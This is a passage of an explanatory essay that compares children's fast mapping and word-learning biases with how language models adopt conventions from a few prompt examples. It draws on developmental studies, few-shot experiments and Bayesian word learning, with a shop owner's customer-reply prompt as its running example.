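# What fast mapping research suggests about how language models adopt conventions from a few examples

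## Fast mapping and in-context learning

Fast mapping is a child's quick first guess at the meaning of a new word after hearing it once or a few times. The guess is partial and often wrong, and a slower process called extended mapping turns it into the meaning that adults share. Psychologists have used the term "fast mapping" since 1978. Language models have a similar-looking ability called in-context learning. A model given a few examples of a task in its input will usually continue in the same manner, although nothing in the model has changed. Someone who shows a model two business letters can get a third in the same style without describing the style.

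A few examples always fit more than one generalization, yet children and language models both settle on a specific one. Child psychologists have spent nearly fifty years studying how children do this, how well they do it, and when they go wrong. People now steer language models with examples every day, sometimes without meaning to. Some of the findings about children may apply to these models, but others may not, because children and models learn in very different ways before they see the first example.

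### One example, many meanings

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form in 1960. In his example, a linguist is working out an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of the language says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The guess is sensible, but the scene fits other translations equally well: an undetached part of a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after learning the local words for "same" and "one", and translating those words raises the same difficulty.

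Quine argued that rival translations of a language could fit all the facts about how people use it. Psychologists borrowed his rabbit example for a more modest problem, in which a child merely has too little evidence so far. The word learning entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a child who sees someone point and hears "rabbit". The child has to work out that the word does not mean "rabbit leg" or "furry". Seeing a furry cat that nobody calls a rabbit would rule out "furry", but children cannot wait for every such case to turn up. Literate adults know between 30,000 and 60,000 words, by the encyclopedia's estimate, and to reach that a child has to learn at least a handful every day.

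### The "chromium" experiment

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, wanted to know how much a child could learn about a word from one casual encounter, with no hint that there was anything to learn. They chose the colour olive green, for which most young children have no separate name, and called it "chromium". After a pilot with 14 children, they ran the main experiment with 19, aged between three years and three years ten months. Ten knew at least nine colour words, and the other nine knew four or fewer.

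The nursery-school teacher introduced the word during an ordinary activity, such as setting out snacks. The teacher drew the child's attention to two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could work out from the mention of red that "chromium" was a colour word, but could also ignore the word and still bring the right tray by avoiding the red one.

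A research assistant had given the children four tests of colour words and colour matching seven to ten days before this encounter, and repeated them seven to ten days after it. Ten weeks later the children met the word twice more, two days apart, and the assistant repeated the tests after another seven to ten days. In the comprehension test, the child saw nine colours and had to point to the chromium one. In the naming test, the child said what colour olive was. In the third test, the child said whether various words were colours, including "purple", "cold", "chromium" and the nonsense word "tearval". In the fourth, the child sorted strips of coloured paper into matching boxes, which showed whether she could tell olive from green, brown and grey. Separate control groups, who never heard the teacher's request, took the comprehension, naming and sorting tests.

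| Result | After one encounter | After three encounters | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed to olive for "chromium" | 8 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 6 of 20 |
| Scored as correct on comprehension | 47% | 63% | 35% |
| Changed their name for olive | 33% of 15 | 67% of 15 | 27% of 18 |
| Judged "chromium" a colour and "tearval" not | 4 of the 8 who understood the task | 6 of the 12 who understood it | no control group |
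| Made sorting errors with olive | 17% of 18 | 6% of 18 | 25% of 12 |

Two later accounts of these results differ sharply. Wojcik (2013), in *Remembering New Words*, reports that eight of the 19 children showed comprehension after the first delay and ten after the second, and calls this the first demonstration that children can learn and retain a word's meaning from a brief exposure. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, writes that the exposed children were "scarcely more likely than controls" to pick the right colour, and that fewer than one in ten seemed to have linked the word to its meaning.

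Both have their numbers right. The figure of eight counts all the children who pointed to olive, including those who guessed. Six of the 20 control children also pointed to olive, nearly three times as many as random pointing among nine colours would produce. In the pilot, olive had been the only colour on the table without a familiar name, and some children apparently chose it for that reason alone. Carey and Bartlett suspected that it still looked like the odd one out. At the controls' rate, about six of the 19 exposed children would have pointed to olive without hearing the word, so the teacher's request accounts for perhaps two of the eight.

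Carey and Bartlett's own scoring was slightly more generous, because it gave credit to children who consistently mixed up olive with a neighbouring colour. This scoring produced the figures of 47 and 35 per cent, a difference they report as not significant. The gap was wider after the second round, but still not significant at the usual .05 level (p < .08). By the end, one child in 19 produced the word, understood it and classed it as a colour, and Swingley's "fewer than one in ten" fits this much stricter count.

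The pointing test is weak evidence that one exposure taught anybody what "chromium" meant. The other tests are better evidence that it taught some children something. One child called olive "crum" a week after the teacher's request. Half of those who understood the question about colour words accepted "chromium" and rejected "tearval", so they were not just saying yes to any odd-sounding word. Others, asked to name olive, said "I forgot" or "that's a hard one", as if they knew the colour had its own name but had forgotten it. The sorting results are less clear. Errors with olive fell from 56 per cent before the exposure to 17 per cent after it, but the controls had started lower, at 33 per cent, and practice improved sorting in general. The naming result for the second round is statistically significant (p < .03), but the controls named olive twice, at most six weeks apart, while about three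 months separated the exposed children's first test from their last, so some of the change may have come with time.

Carey and Bartlett also followed each child through the tests and found that what they had learned varied. Eight children learned nothing, and two more possibly nothing. Among the remaining nine, some knew that "chromium" was a colour but not which one. Two thought it was another word for green. They were wrong, but nothing in the scene with the trays ruled out that meaning, so the children faced a small version of the gavagai problem.

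Carey and Bartlett were surprised that the children with many colour words did no better than those with few. They compared this result with a dissertation by Rice, from the same year, on 11 children of similar age who knew no colour words. Those children needed an average of 85 trials before they could answer "red" when Rice pointed to a red thing. A child who already understands that colours have names can learn a little from one exposure, but a child who doesn't may need dozens.

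Later researchers mostly used easier tests. As Swingley recounts, they taught the words more explicitly, shortened or dropped the delay, cut the choices to two, and kept largely to names for objects and simple actions. Under these conditions, young children guess very well. *Word learning in children* (1987) extended the method to words for shapes and textures, and found that even two-year-olds could narrow down what a new word meant, most successfully for shapes. When the context was compelling enough, they did not need an explicit contrast such as "not the red one". Quick guessing is therefore well established, but few experiments have checked whether children remember the guess a week later. The experiment that gave fast mapping its name was one of the few that did.

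### Examples in a prompt

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts large amounts of existing text well. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A chatbot's prompt includes whatever the user types and any instructions the company running the service added beforehand.

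Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They put demonstrations into the prompt, each a sample request with its answer, then added a new request for the model to answer. A translation prompt might contain several English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence alone. A "zero-shot" prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations, a "one-shot" prompt has one demonstration, and a "few-shot" prompt has several, typically 10 to 100 in this paper. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with many. Larger models tended to gain more from demonstrations. The weights did not change during these tests, so any learning took place in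 how the model processed the prompt.

Brown and colleagues cite Carey and Bartlett's study of children when describing a small test of GPT-3. They gave the model the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence that used it. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote about having one as a gift from an uncle and playing it at home. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model used a past tense, "screeghed", in a slightly awkward sentence. All the sentences were at least plausible. But the test was informal, covered only a handful of words, and left out the hard part of the children's task. The model was given each word's meaning, whereas the children had to infer one from a remark about trays and remember it for a week.

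It is also unclear how much of this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues describe a scale between learning a new task from the demonstrations and recognising one from training. A model must learn translation in training, since no one could learn French from twenty sentence pairs, while using a nonsense word looks more like new learning. They add that it is not clear what people learn from scratch either. The children who picked up "chromium", for example, already knew what a colour word was.

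### Conventions, norms and a refund

Examples often teach a learner a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates David Lewis's 1969 account, which most philosophers still start from. On this account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by acting alike and could do so in more than one way. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the group settles on one. Everyone eats and sleeps, but these regularities are not conventions because conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, are "up to us". In the looser sense that suits prompts, a convention is a shared way of doing something that could have been different, such as a name, a format or a tone. Words are also conventions. English speakers could have called olive green "chromium", as one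 group of nursery teachers did for a few weeks.

A norm has more force than a convention. In *Norms*, Williams and Gibbs describe norms as the standards by which people approve or disapprove of behaviour, and they distinguish a norm from a statistical average of what people do. If everyone in an office happens to write short emails, brevity is at most a convention there, but it becomes a norm once people treat a long email as a mistake.

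Suppose a small online shop uses a language model to draft replies to its customers. The owner has put two past messages into the prompt, each with the reply a staff member wrote. One customer had received a cracked mug and got a cheerful two-line apology and a refund. The other had waited three weeks for a parcel and got a similar but even shorter reply. A new message follows, from a customer who no longer likes a lamp bought four months ago.

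The two replies are both short and friendly, and both give a refund. The owner could have meant to show any one of these features or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. There are more if the circumstances matter, since the shop was at fault both times and this time it is not. A short, friendly refusal would follow the convention on some of these readings and break it on others. The examples also leave open whether any of these features is a norm. The replies may be short because the owner would send back a long one for rewriting, or because the member of staff was in a hurry. Some mistakes would also matter more than others, since a stray joke would do little harm but a policy of refunding everyone who complains could ruin the shop.

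*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes tests that deliberately create this ambiguity. Two features of the demonstrations predict the answer equally well, so the model's choice between them depends on its own biases. GPT-3 models showed a strong bias toward sentiment over surface features such as punctuation. Adding an instruction could shift such biases, though strong ones were hard to overcome.

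Companies that sell models warn their customers about the same thing. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to set format, tone and structure, and tells developers to vary them enough that Claude does not pick up "unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* advises developers to add clear instructions for the same reason. In its illustration, the model turns a product description into a list of labelled fields. Google says it added one example to get the labels in lower case, and this worked. But the output also gained a "product" field, which appeared in the example but not in the output produced without it. The extra field does no harm here, but the refund in the shop's prompt could carry over in the same way.

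### The argument by analogy

A child can learn something about a new word from one example only because she already has assumptions about what new words tend to mean. Similarly, a model can continue from two example replies only because training has biased it toward certain interpretations of what such replies have in common. The mapping either one forms in the moment may not last. Whether the learner treats an example as a single occurrence or as a rule depends on who presented it, in what words, and whether they did so on purpose. This would mean that anyone who controls the examples can steer the learner, even by accident if they choose carelessly. Each of these claims could be true of children and false of models, or true of both for unrelated reasons, so each needs separate evidence for children and for models.

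### Two kinds of learner

Language models learn from far more language than children do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Developers routinely train models on trillions of words, and one trillion is already 25,000 times 40 million.

Children also get better at using what they hear, and Frank measured by how much. He took parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and fitted a model in which a child's ability at age *t* is

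θ = ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*,

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, *a*₀ a reference age and *H* a constant for waking hours. The odds that the child says a given word grow with e^θ, and therefore with *t* raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, evidence for a word fills up like a bucket under a steady drip, and each hearing counts as much as the last. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. Between the second and third birthdays the odds for a given word would rise by half if κ were 1. At 10.6 they rise about seventyfold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, Frank notes, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

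He then trained small GPT-2-style language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their values clustered around 1, meaning that they improved in steady proportion to the amount of text, without accelerating. The evidence for children is a statistical fit to parents' reports, which does not identify what makes their learning accelerate. Possible causes include maturing memory, faster processing, and the help that known words give in learning new ones.

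Frank's comparison concerns the slow learning that happens in training, which is a different process from in-context learning. He observes that in-context learning typically appears only in models trained on far more data than any child receives. That still affects what to expect from the shop's prompt. A model trained on trillions of words has very likely processed many customer-service replies, so two more may do little except indicate which kind is wanted. The three-year-old with the trays had much less to go on, but she had seen trays, carried them and dealt with teachers, and she was still changing as a learner between encounters with "chromium". A model with fixed weights does not change between prompts, so if the owner leaves the two replies out of tomorrow's prompt, they will have no effect on the answers it drafts.

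## The assumptions that make one example informative

Psychologists have described four assumptions that help children guess what a new object name means from a single example: the whole-object assumption, the taxonomic assumption, the shape bias and mutual exclusivity. In *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, a chapter first printed in 1991, Markman (2012) argues that children must have such biases because their word learning takes off at about 18 months, when they can still handle very little information at once.

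### Four assumptions about new words

Under the whole-object assumption, a new word names an entire object rather than a part or property of it. A child who hears "rabbit" while someone points at one doesn't consider that it might mean "leg" or "furry". In *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* (2024), three- and four-year-olds also applied new nouns to objects more than to places, and adults had a stronger preference for objects.

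The taxonomic assumption is that a word for one thing also covers other things of the same kind, such as another dog, and not things that go with it, such as the dog's food. Young children often group things that go together, but hearing a new name for an object makes them more likely to group it with others of its kind. When Markman and colleagues showed two- and three-year-olds two different dogs and some dog food, the children tended to put a dog with the food. If the experimenter first called one of the dogs by an unfamiliar word, they were more likely to choose the two dogs. In another experiment, children watched a doll repeatedly sit down in a chair. Those who heard "see the bif" then picked objects of the same kind, while those who heard "see this" grouped the objects by the event they had watched.

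The shape bias makes "the same kind" more precise. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, told them its made-up name, and asked which other objects had that name. The other objects differed from the first in shape, size or texture. All three age groups gave shape the most weight, and this preference grew with age. In young children, the preference for shape was much weaker when the experimenters used no name and asked only which objects belonged together.

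The form of the sentence matters too. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) summarises later experiments by the same group and reports that by the age of three, children extend a count noun ("a dax") by shape but an adjective by colour or texture. The teacher's phrase "the chromium one" put the new word where an adjective goes, which hinted that it didn't name the tray.

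Mutual exclusivity is the tendency to assume that a thing has only one name. If a child who knows the word "truck" sees a truck and an unfamiliar gadget, she hands over the gadget when someone asks for "the blicket". Markman and Wachtel (1988) also tested what happens when there is no unfamiliar object to take the new name. They told three-year-olds a new word, showed them a picture, and asked whether the word meant the whole object or one part of it, tracing each with a finger. The children chose the part in 20 per cent of trials when the object was unfamiliar, and in 57 per cent when they already had a name for it. Mutual exclusivity can therefore override the whole-object assumption and help children learn words for parts, like "handle" and "wheel".

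Infants don't start out with this habit. Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word learning strategy*, showed infants a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, and measured where they looked when they heard a new word. At 14 months they looked more at the familiar object, the opposite of what mutual exclusivity predicts. At 16 months they showed no preference, and at 17 months they looked more at the unfamiliar object.

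All four assumptions are defaults that children must sometimes drop. *Constraint on word-learning constraints* lists words that children couldn't learn if they always kept to these assumptions. A child can't learn that "Spot" names a single dog while assuming that every name covers a kind, or learn "animal" while assuming that a dog can only be called "dog". Words for substances are another exception. In the thesis *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, two-year-olds who heard a new word for something non-solid applied it to more of the same substance and ignored differences in shape, size and number.

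### Where the assumptions come from

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for these defaults, and each has different implications for whether we should expect a language model to have similar ones. If the defaults are an innate part of how children learn words, there is no particular reason to expect a model to share them. If children learn them from regularities in their language, a model trained on that language might too. If they come from working out what a speaker intends, whether a model has them depends on how well it can do that from text alone.

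As Grassmann (2009) summarises it, Markman held that children have the mutual exclusivity constraint before they learn words, and that it grows out of how they first sort things into categories. The substance experiments offer some support for another kind of early constraint. Two-year-olds who could not yet produce the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some milk" distinguished objects from substances as well as those who could, so they had probably not learned the distinction from that grammar.

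Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) argued in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* that children learn the shape bias from the names they already know. A child who has learned enough words like "ball" and "cup", each of which names things of similar shape, could notice that names in general go with shapes. Smith and Pereira report that more than 70 per cent of the nouns two-year-olds know are of this kind.

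Smith and colleagues tested this by teaching the bias to children too young to have it. Eight 17-month-olds came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of odd-looking objects. The two objects in each pair shared a shape and a made-up name ("wif", "zup", "dax" or "lug") but differed in everything else. Halfway through each play session, the experimenter brought out a third object with a different shape, which matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture. She said, for example, "Oh, that's not a wif", and put it away.

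Afterwards the children extended the four names to new objects of the same shape 88 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for eight untrained children and 33 per cent by chance. When both the names and the objects were new, they chose by shape 70 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the untrained group. According to parents, the trained children gained an average of 41 object names outside the laboratory over eight weeks, and the untrained children gained 14. The two groups gained other kinds of words at the same rate.

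The parents might have started naming more things at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every family came in for weekly sessions. They split 24 children into three groups and varied what the sessions taught.

| Training | Used the taught property for trained categories | Used shape for new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Names for pairs with the same shape | 66% | 65% |
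| Names for pairs with the same colour or texture | 67% | 34% |
| Same-shape pairs without names | 62% | 32% |

All three groups learned what the objects in a pair had in common. Only the children who heard names for same-shape pairs came to expect other names to follow shape, and only their vocabularies grew faster. Each group had eight children and parents reported the vocabulary figures, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the comparison with the unnamed pairs is a good one, because those children handled the same objects and didn't come to expect names to follow shape. Smith and colleagues concluded that built-in constraints may not be needed, but left open whether children must already perceive shape as a separate property to learn this expectation.

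Experience might also explain other assumptions. Aslin and Wang (2021) discuss the idea that children develop the whole-object bias because they hear basic names for objects more often than words for properties, so guessing that a new word names an object is usually right.

For the third explanation, Eve Clark proposed that speakers expect one another to use the conventional word for a thing, and that any two words differ in meaning. A child who hears "blicket" can then reason that an adult who wanted the truck would have said "truck". On this account, mutual exclusivity follows from treating words as conventions, so the child doesn't need a rule that each object has only one name.

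Two-year-olds can use a speaker's purposes to learn a word. In an experiment by Akhtar and Tomasello (1996), described in the lecture slides *Word learning biases*, an adult showed children some objects without naming them. She then said "Let's find the toma", went to a toy barn that held one of them, and could not open the door. The children never saw the object while they heard the word, but they worked out that "toma" was the object she had been trying to reach. Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016) found a related effect with mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. Children who heard only audio recordings of speakers did not accept two names for one thing, and the researchers concluded that relaxing the assumption depends on information from the communicative situation.

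These explanations are compatible, and different assumptions may have different origins. The evidence for learning is strongest for the shape bias, because Smith and colleagues produced it by training. The origin of mutual exclusivity is harder to determine, since a child will reach for the gadget whether they are reasoning about the speaker, following a rule or just drawn to new things. Samuelson and McMurray (2017), in *What does it take to learn a word?*, write that recent work is converging on general processes working on richly structured input, and moving away from constraints specific to language. Samuelson also helped train the toddlers in the shape bias study, so the review comes from someone with a side in the dispute.

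### Remembering a fact about an object

If children had a dedicated system for learning words, they should handle words differently from other information. Markson and Bloom tested this in 1997 with preschoolers, using familiar and unfamiliar objects. During a game, the experimenter referred to one unfamiliar object by a new name ("the koba") and mentioned a fact about another ("the thing my uncle gave to me"). The children remembered the name and the fact equally well, even after a month. Markson and Bloom concluded that fast mapping is not limited to words. They also made the bolder claim that their results were evidence against a dedicated system for learning words.

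Waxman and Booth objected in 2000 that remembering the link between a word and an object is only one part of learning the word, because a child who knows "koba" must also know that it applies to other kobas. They taught preschoolers either a name for an object or the fact about the uncle, then asked whether it applied to other objects. Children who had learned the name applied it only to objects of the right kind. Those who had learned the fact left out some objects of that kind and included some of other kinds.

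But if someone's uncle gave them one mug, it doesn't follow that he gave them every mug. Holland, Mather and colleagues repeated the test in *Get Your Facts Right* (2016) with a fact that could more reasonably apply to a whole kind. They told each three- or four-year-old one thing about an unfamiliar piece of plumbing or hardware: "it's called a modi", "my uncle gave it to me" or "it's from a place called Modi". The 61 children who could still identify the object then saw twelve others, two of which had its shape. When asked to pick out any others that the name or fact applied to, 84 per cent of those who had learned the name chose exactly those two, as did 76 per cent of those who had learned the place and 38 per cent of those who had learned about the uncle. The difference between the name and place groups was not statistically significant.

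Markson and Bloom's finding therefore gives less reason to assume a dedicated system, at least for forming and keeping the link between an object and what someone said about it. Holland and colleagues' result weakens the main objection to that finding, though they acknowledge that similar behaviour doesn't prove a shared mechanism. The UCSD Cognitive Development Lab's *Is Word Learning Special?* reports the same pattern in children taught words, facts or abstract symbols for unfamiliar objects.

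Children can also pick up a fact in passing and judge whether it applies to one object or a whole kind. This makes it at least reasonable to compare fast mapping with how language models adopt conventions from a prompt, which are seldom single words. If fast mapping applied only to words, it would have little to do with conventions about refunds or the length of a letter.

### Repetition in small language models

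Training a model only on what adults say to children is a good way to test whether text alone can produce mutual exclusivity. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 such models on about four million words of American speech to children. They used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and came in three sizes from 2.9 million to 33.5 million weights.

Cacioli gave each model a short text such as "there is a ball and a cup. this is a" and measured the probability that the next word would be "ball". He then inserted the sentence "that is a ball" before the last phrase. He reasoned that if the models had mutual exclusivity, "ball" should become less likely, because one of the two objects already had that name. Instead, it became more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of tests, depending on the models' size and amount of training. On average, its probability rose by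 a factor of about 1.8 in the largest, most trained models and by more than 4 in some of the smallest.

The training text explains the direction of this effect. When an adult says "ball" or "cup" to a child, the same word turns up again within the next three sentences more than a third of the time. Only 524 of almost 894,000 sentences mention two of the nine test nouns. The models learned that a word someone has just used is likely to be used again. The effect was weaker in models that were better at predicting text, but Cacioli found no sign that it was about to reverse.

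He also tried made-up words, which some models appeared to assign to unnamed objects. But they did so more often when he removed the familiar object from the text, on six items out of eight rather than fewer than three. There was then no familiar object to exclude, so the models were just giving higher probability to made-up words after processing another made-up word, whose internal representation was similar.

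Children tested for mutual exclusivity see two objects and hear one new word, whereas Cacioli's main test gave models two known words and no objects. A parent who says "that is a ball, this is a" might easily say "ball" again. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that such models repeat recent words, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept two names for one thing. Its largest model was also about 5,000 times smaller than GPT-3. Cacioli suggests that mutual exclusivity requires something for the names to refer to, and cites models trained on both speech and images that do show it. He adds that this evidence comes from comparing separate studies, since no single study tested models with and without images.

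### New names for pictures

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, do have objects to attach names to. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 90 visual concepts. Thirty were familiar things such as a chair, thirty were hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and thirty resembled nothing in the real world. Each had a made-up name; the chair, for example, was called a "blomwich". The researchers used image generators and standard editing to alter the pictures in 11 ways, including changing the colour, texture, background or shape, and adding or removing parts. They applied each change in up to 20 increasingly severe steps, for a total of 19,176 images.

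The models were three small ones with downloadable weights (Qwen-2 VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B and Molmo-2 8B) and two older, lightweight commercial ones (GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

In one test, a model received the original picture with its new name, four similar-looking pictures with ordinary captions, and then an altered version of the original with a caption to complete. All five models used the new name least for familiar things, more for hybrids, and most for objects unlike anything real. GPT-4o Mini preferred the ordinary word especially strongly for familiar things. For the three downloadable models, Tür and colleagues also measured the probability of the new name as a caption and found a broadly similar pattern.

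The researchers compare this to mutual exclusivity, because a thing that already had a name was slow to get another. The two are only loosely similar. The caption began "This image is best described by the reference", and "chair" describes a chair well, so someone who had accepted "blomwich" as a second name might still write "chair". The researchers didn't give people any version of this test, so we don't know whether people would have used the new names more.

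In another test, thirty adults saw the original and the altered picture side by side and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the new name. They judged 800 pairs in total, with three ratings for each pair. The models answered the same question.

People and models largely agreed on which changes mattered. Adding or removing parts lowered ratings most, followed by distorting the shape and coarsening the artistic style, while colour and background generally made little difference. The correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini. This is good evidence that the models have something like a shape bias, even for objects that could not have appeared in their training.

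But the models went on accepting the names for much longer. By the tenth step of removing parts or distorting the shape, the average human rating had dropped below 3, on the "disagree" side of the scale, while most models were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated the invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models made little distinction. People may have been stricter about the invented objects because they know what makes something a rabbit, even without an ear, but don't know what defines an object they first saw a minute ago.

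Some of the models' high ratings may have come from a general tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave Qwen-2 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. It most often answered 3, "somewhat disagree", but it answered 6, "agree", 30 per cent of the time. The human participants also saw unrelated pairs as attention checks, and none of them failed. The researchers tested only Qwen-2 this way, so it isn't clear how much the same tendency affected the other four models.

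A model's ratings also did not reliably predict how it would use a name. For GPT-4o Mini, the correlation between accepting a name and producing it was 0.29, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking a model whether it agrees with a convention may therefore reveal little about whether the model will follow it.

### Practice at learning words

The toddlers in Smith's study became better at learning names by practising on four of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tried a similar idea on language models with a method called Minnow. They grouped sentences that contained the same fairly rare word, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a marker. The model had to predict each sentence in a group from the ones before it. The same marker stood for a different word in every group, so the model could not memorise its meaning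 and had to work it out from the sentences, which for "ski" were about winter and snowy mountains.

Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on datasets of 5.8 million and 7.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what a child hears in a year. They tested each model by giving it four example sentences for each of four words held back from training, then asking which of those words was missing from another sentence. The models scored 72 per cent on speech to children and 77 per cent on a more varied collection. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 71 and 78 per cent without special practice.

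A model can pass this test partly by matching topics, since a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test with Llama-3, in which the examples and the new sentence were about unrelated topics. The model saw one example of each of two new words, such as a noun and a verb, and had to decide which word fitted the new sentence. Llama-3 was right 64 per cent of the time before Minnow training and 83 per cent after it, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The training changed only the model's representations of the marker and of the divider between sentences. This suggests that Llama-3 already had most of the ability and needed a clear signal that it was dealing with a new word.

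The trained model's definitions closely resemble the partial meanings that children form. Given one sentence in which a collector inspects an antique watch, sighs and calls it a "swiz", the model defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The word actually means a deception or trick. The model's definition includes the fakery but omits the intention to deceive, for which the sentence gave little evidence.

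Minnow shows that practice can make a learner good at learning words from a few examples, without anyone building in the four assumptions, but it doesn't show that children acquire the skill this way. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their models generalise by humanlike means, and point out that children can usually connect words with real things, while the models had only text.

### Which features of the two replies would carry over?

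The shop owner's two example replies were short and friendly, and both gave a refund. The experiments on models used single words and pictures, so they can only suggest what a model would learn from these replies. The GPT-3 tests described earlier found a preference for sentiment over punctuation, so a model would probably pick up the friendliness sooner than a habit of using exclamation marks. The refund is also part of what the replies mean, and a third refund would be more likely if larger models share even some of the tendency to repeat that Cacioli found.

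A model's general knowledge of customer service could work against the examples. Many shops wouldn't take back a lamp after four months if the customer had merely stopped liking it, and a model trained on their replies may draft a refusal. These experiments can't show which influence would be stronger, so the owner would have to test it. The captions for "blomwich" suggest that conventions that compete with an established one are the most likely to be lost. If the shop called its refunds "boomerangs", a model might well go back to writing "refund".

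An assumption is useful only when it matches the conventions of whoever gives the examples, and a model's defaults can differ from the owner's. The shape bias works for children because the adults around them use words that mostly follow shape. Smith and colleagues expected that they could teach toddlers a different bias, but that it would speed up learning outside the laboratory only if real words followed it too. A language model's defaults reflect training text and feedback from many businesses and writers, while the owner's reflect one shop. She also knows the circumstances behind each reply. The model has only the two letters, whereas a two-year-old could watch the adult struggle with the barn door and work out what she wanted.

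In the toddlers' training, the experimenter showed two matching objects as examples of a "wif", then brought out a third with the same colour and texture but the wrong shape and said it wasn't one. The owner could similarly add a third example to the prompt that is as short and friendly as the others but turns down a customer who simply changed their mind.

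## How far a few examples should generalise

The refusal that the owner could add to the prompt would rule out a policy of refunding every complaint. But examples can also be informative when they rule nothing out. Suppose someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep". The word might mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". If she then calls two more Dalmatians feps, all three meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" seems much more likely. If the word meant "dog", it would be odd that she never picked a poodle or a terrier.

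Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, called this a suspicious coincidence and built a theory of word learning around it. In their theory, the learner gives each possible meaning a probability and uses Bayes' rule to update it with every new example.

### The size principle

For a hypothesis *h* about what a word means, and a set *X* of *n* examples, the theory gives

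p(*h* | *X*) ∝ p(*h*) × (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ.

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has seen the examples. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner works out the right side for every hypothesis and scales the results to add up to 1. The prior, p(*h*), is how plausible the hypothesis was before any examples, and size(*h*) is the number of things the word would cover if *h* were true. A hypothesis that doesn't cover all the examples gets a probability of zero.

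The size term comes from treating each example as a random draw from everything the word covers. In a world with a hundred dogs, ten of them Dalmatians, a particular Dalmatian has a one in ten chance of being drawn as an example of "Dalmatian" and a one in a hundred chance of being drawn as an example of "dog". These chances multiply with each further draw, so the advantage of narrow hypotheses over broad ones grows exponentially with the number of examples that fit both. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

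Suppose there are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals, each group including the one before. The learner starts with priors of 0.05 for "Dalmatian", 0.75 for "dog" and 0.20 for "animal". "Dog" has the highest prior because it is the word people usually use for a dog. After one Dalmatian, the right side of the formula is 0.05/10 = 0.005 for "Dalmatian", 0.75/100 = 0.0075 for "dog" and 0.20/1,000 = 0.0002 for "animal". Dividing each by their total, 0.0127, gives the second column of figures below.

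| Meaning of "fep" | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 5% | 39.4% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Dog | 75% | 59.1% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| Animal | 20% | 1.6% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

The learner can judge whether a poodle is a fep without settling on one meaning. She adds the probabilities of the meanings that include poodles, "dog" and "animal". The total is about 61 per cent after one Dalmatian and 1.5 per cent after three. If the three examples are instead a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, the probability of "Dalmatian" drops to zero and that of "dog" rises to 99.97 per cent.

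A learner who started out considering every possible set equally likely, and favoured the smallest one that fit, would never extend a word to anything new, because the smallest set that fits any three examples contains only those three things. Priors prevent this, and the assumptions from the previous section help set them. The taxonomic assumption gives a prior of practically zero to "Dalmatians and the Lone Ranger's horse", and mutual exclusivity lowers the prior of any meaning that overlaps with a word the child already knows.

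### One Dalmatian or three

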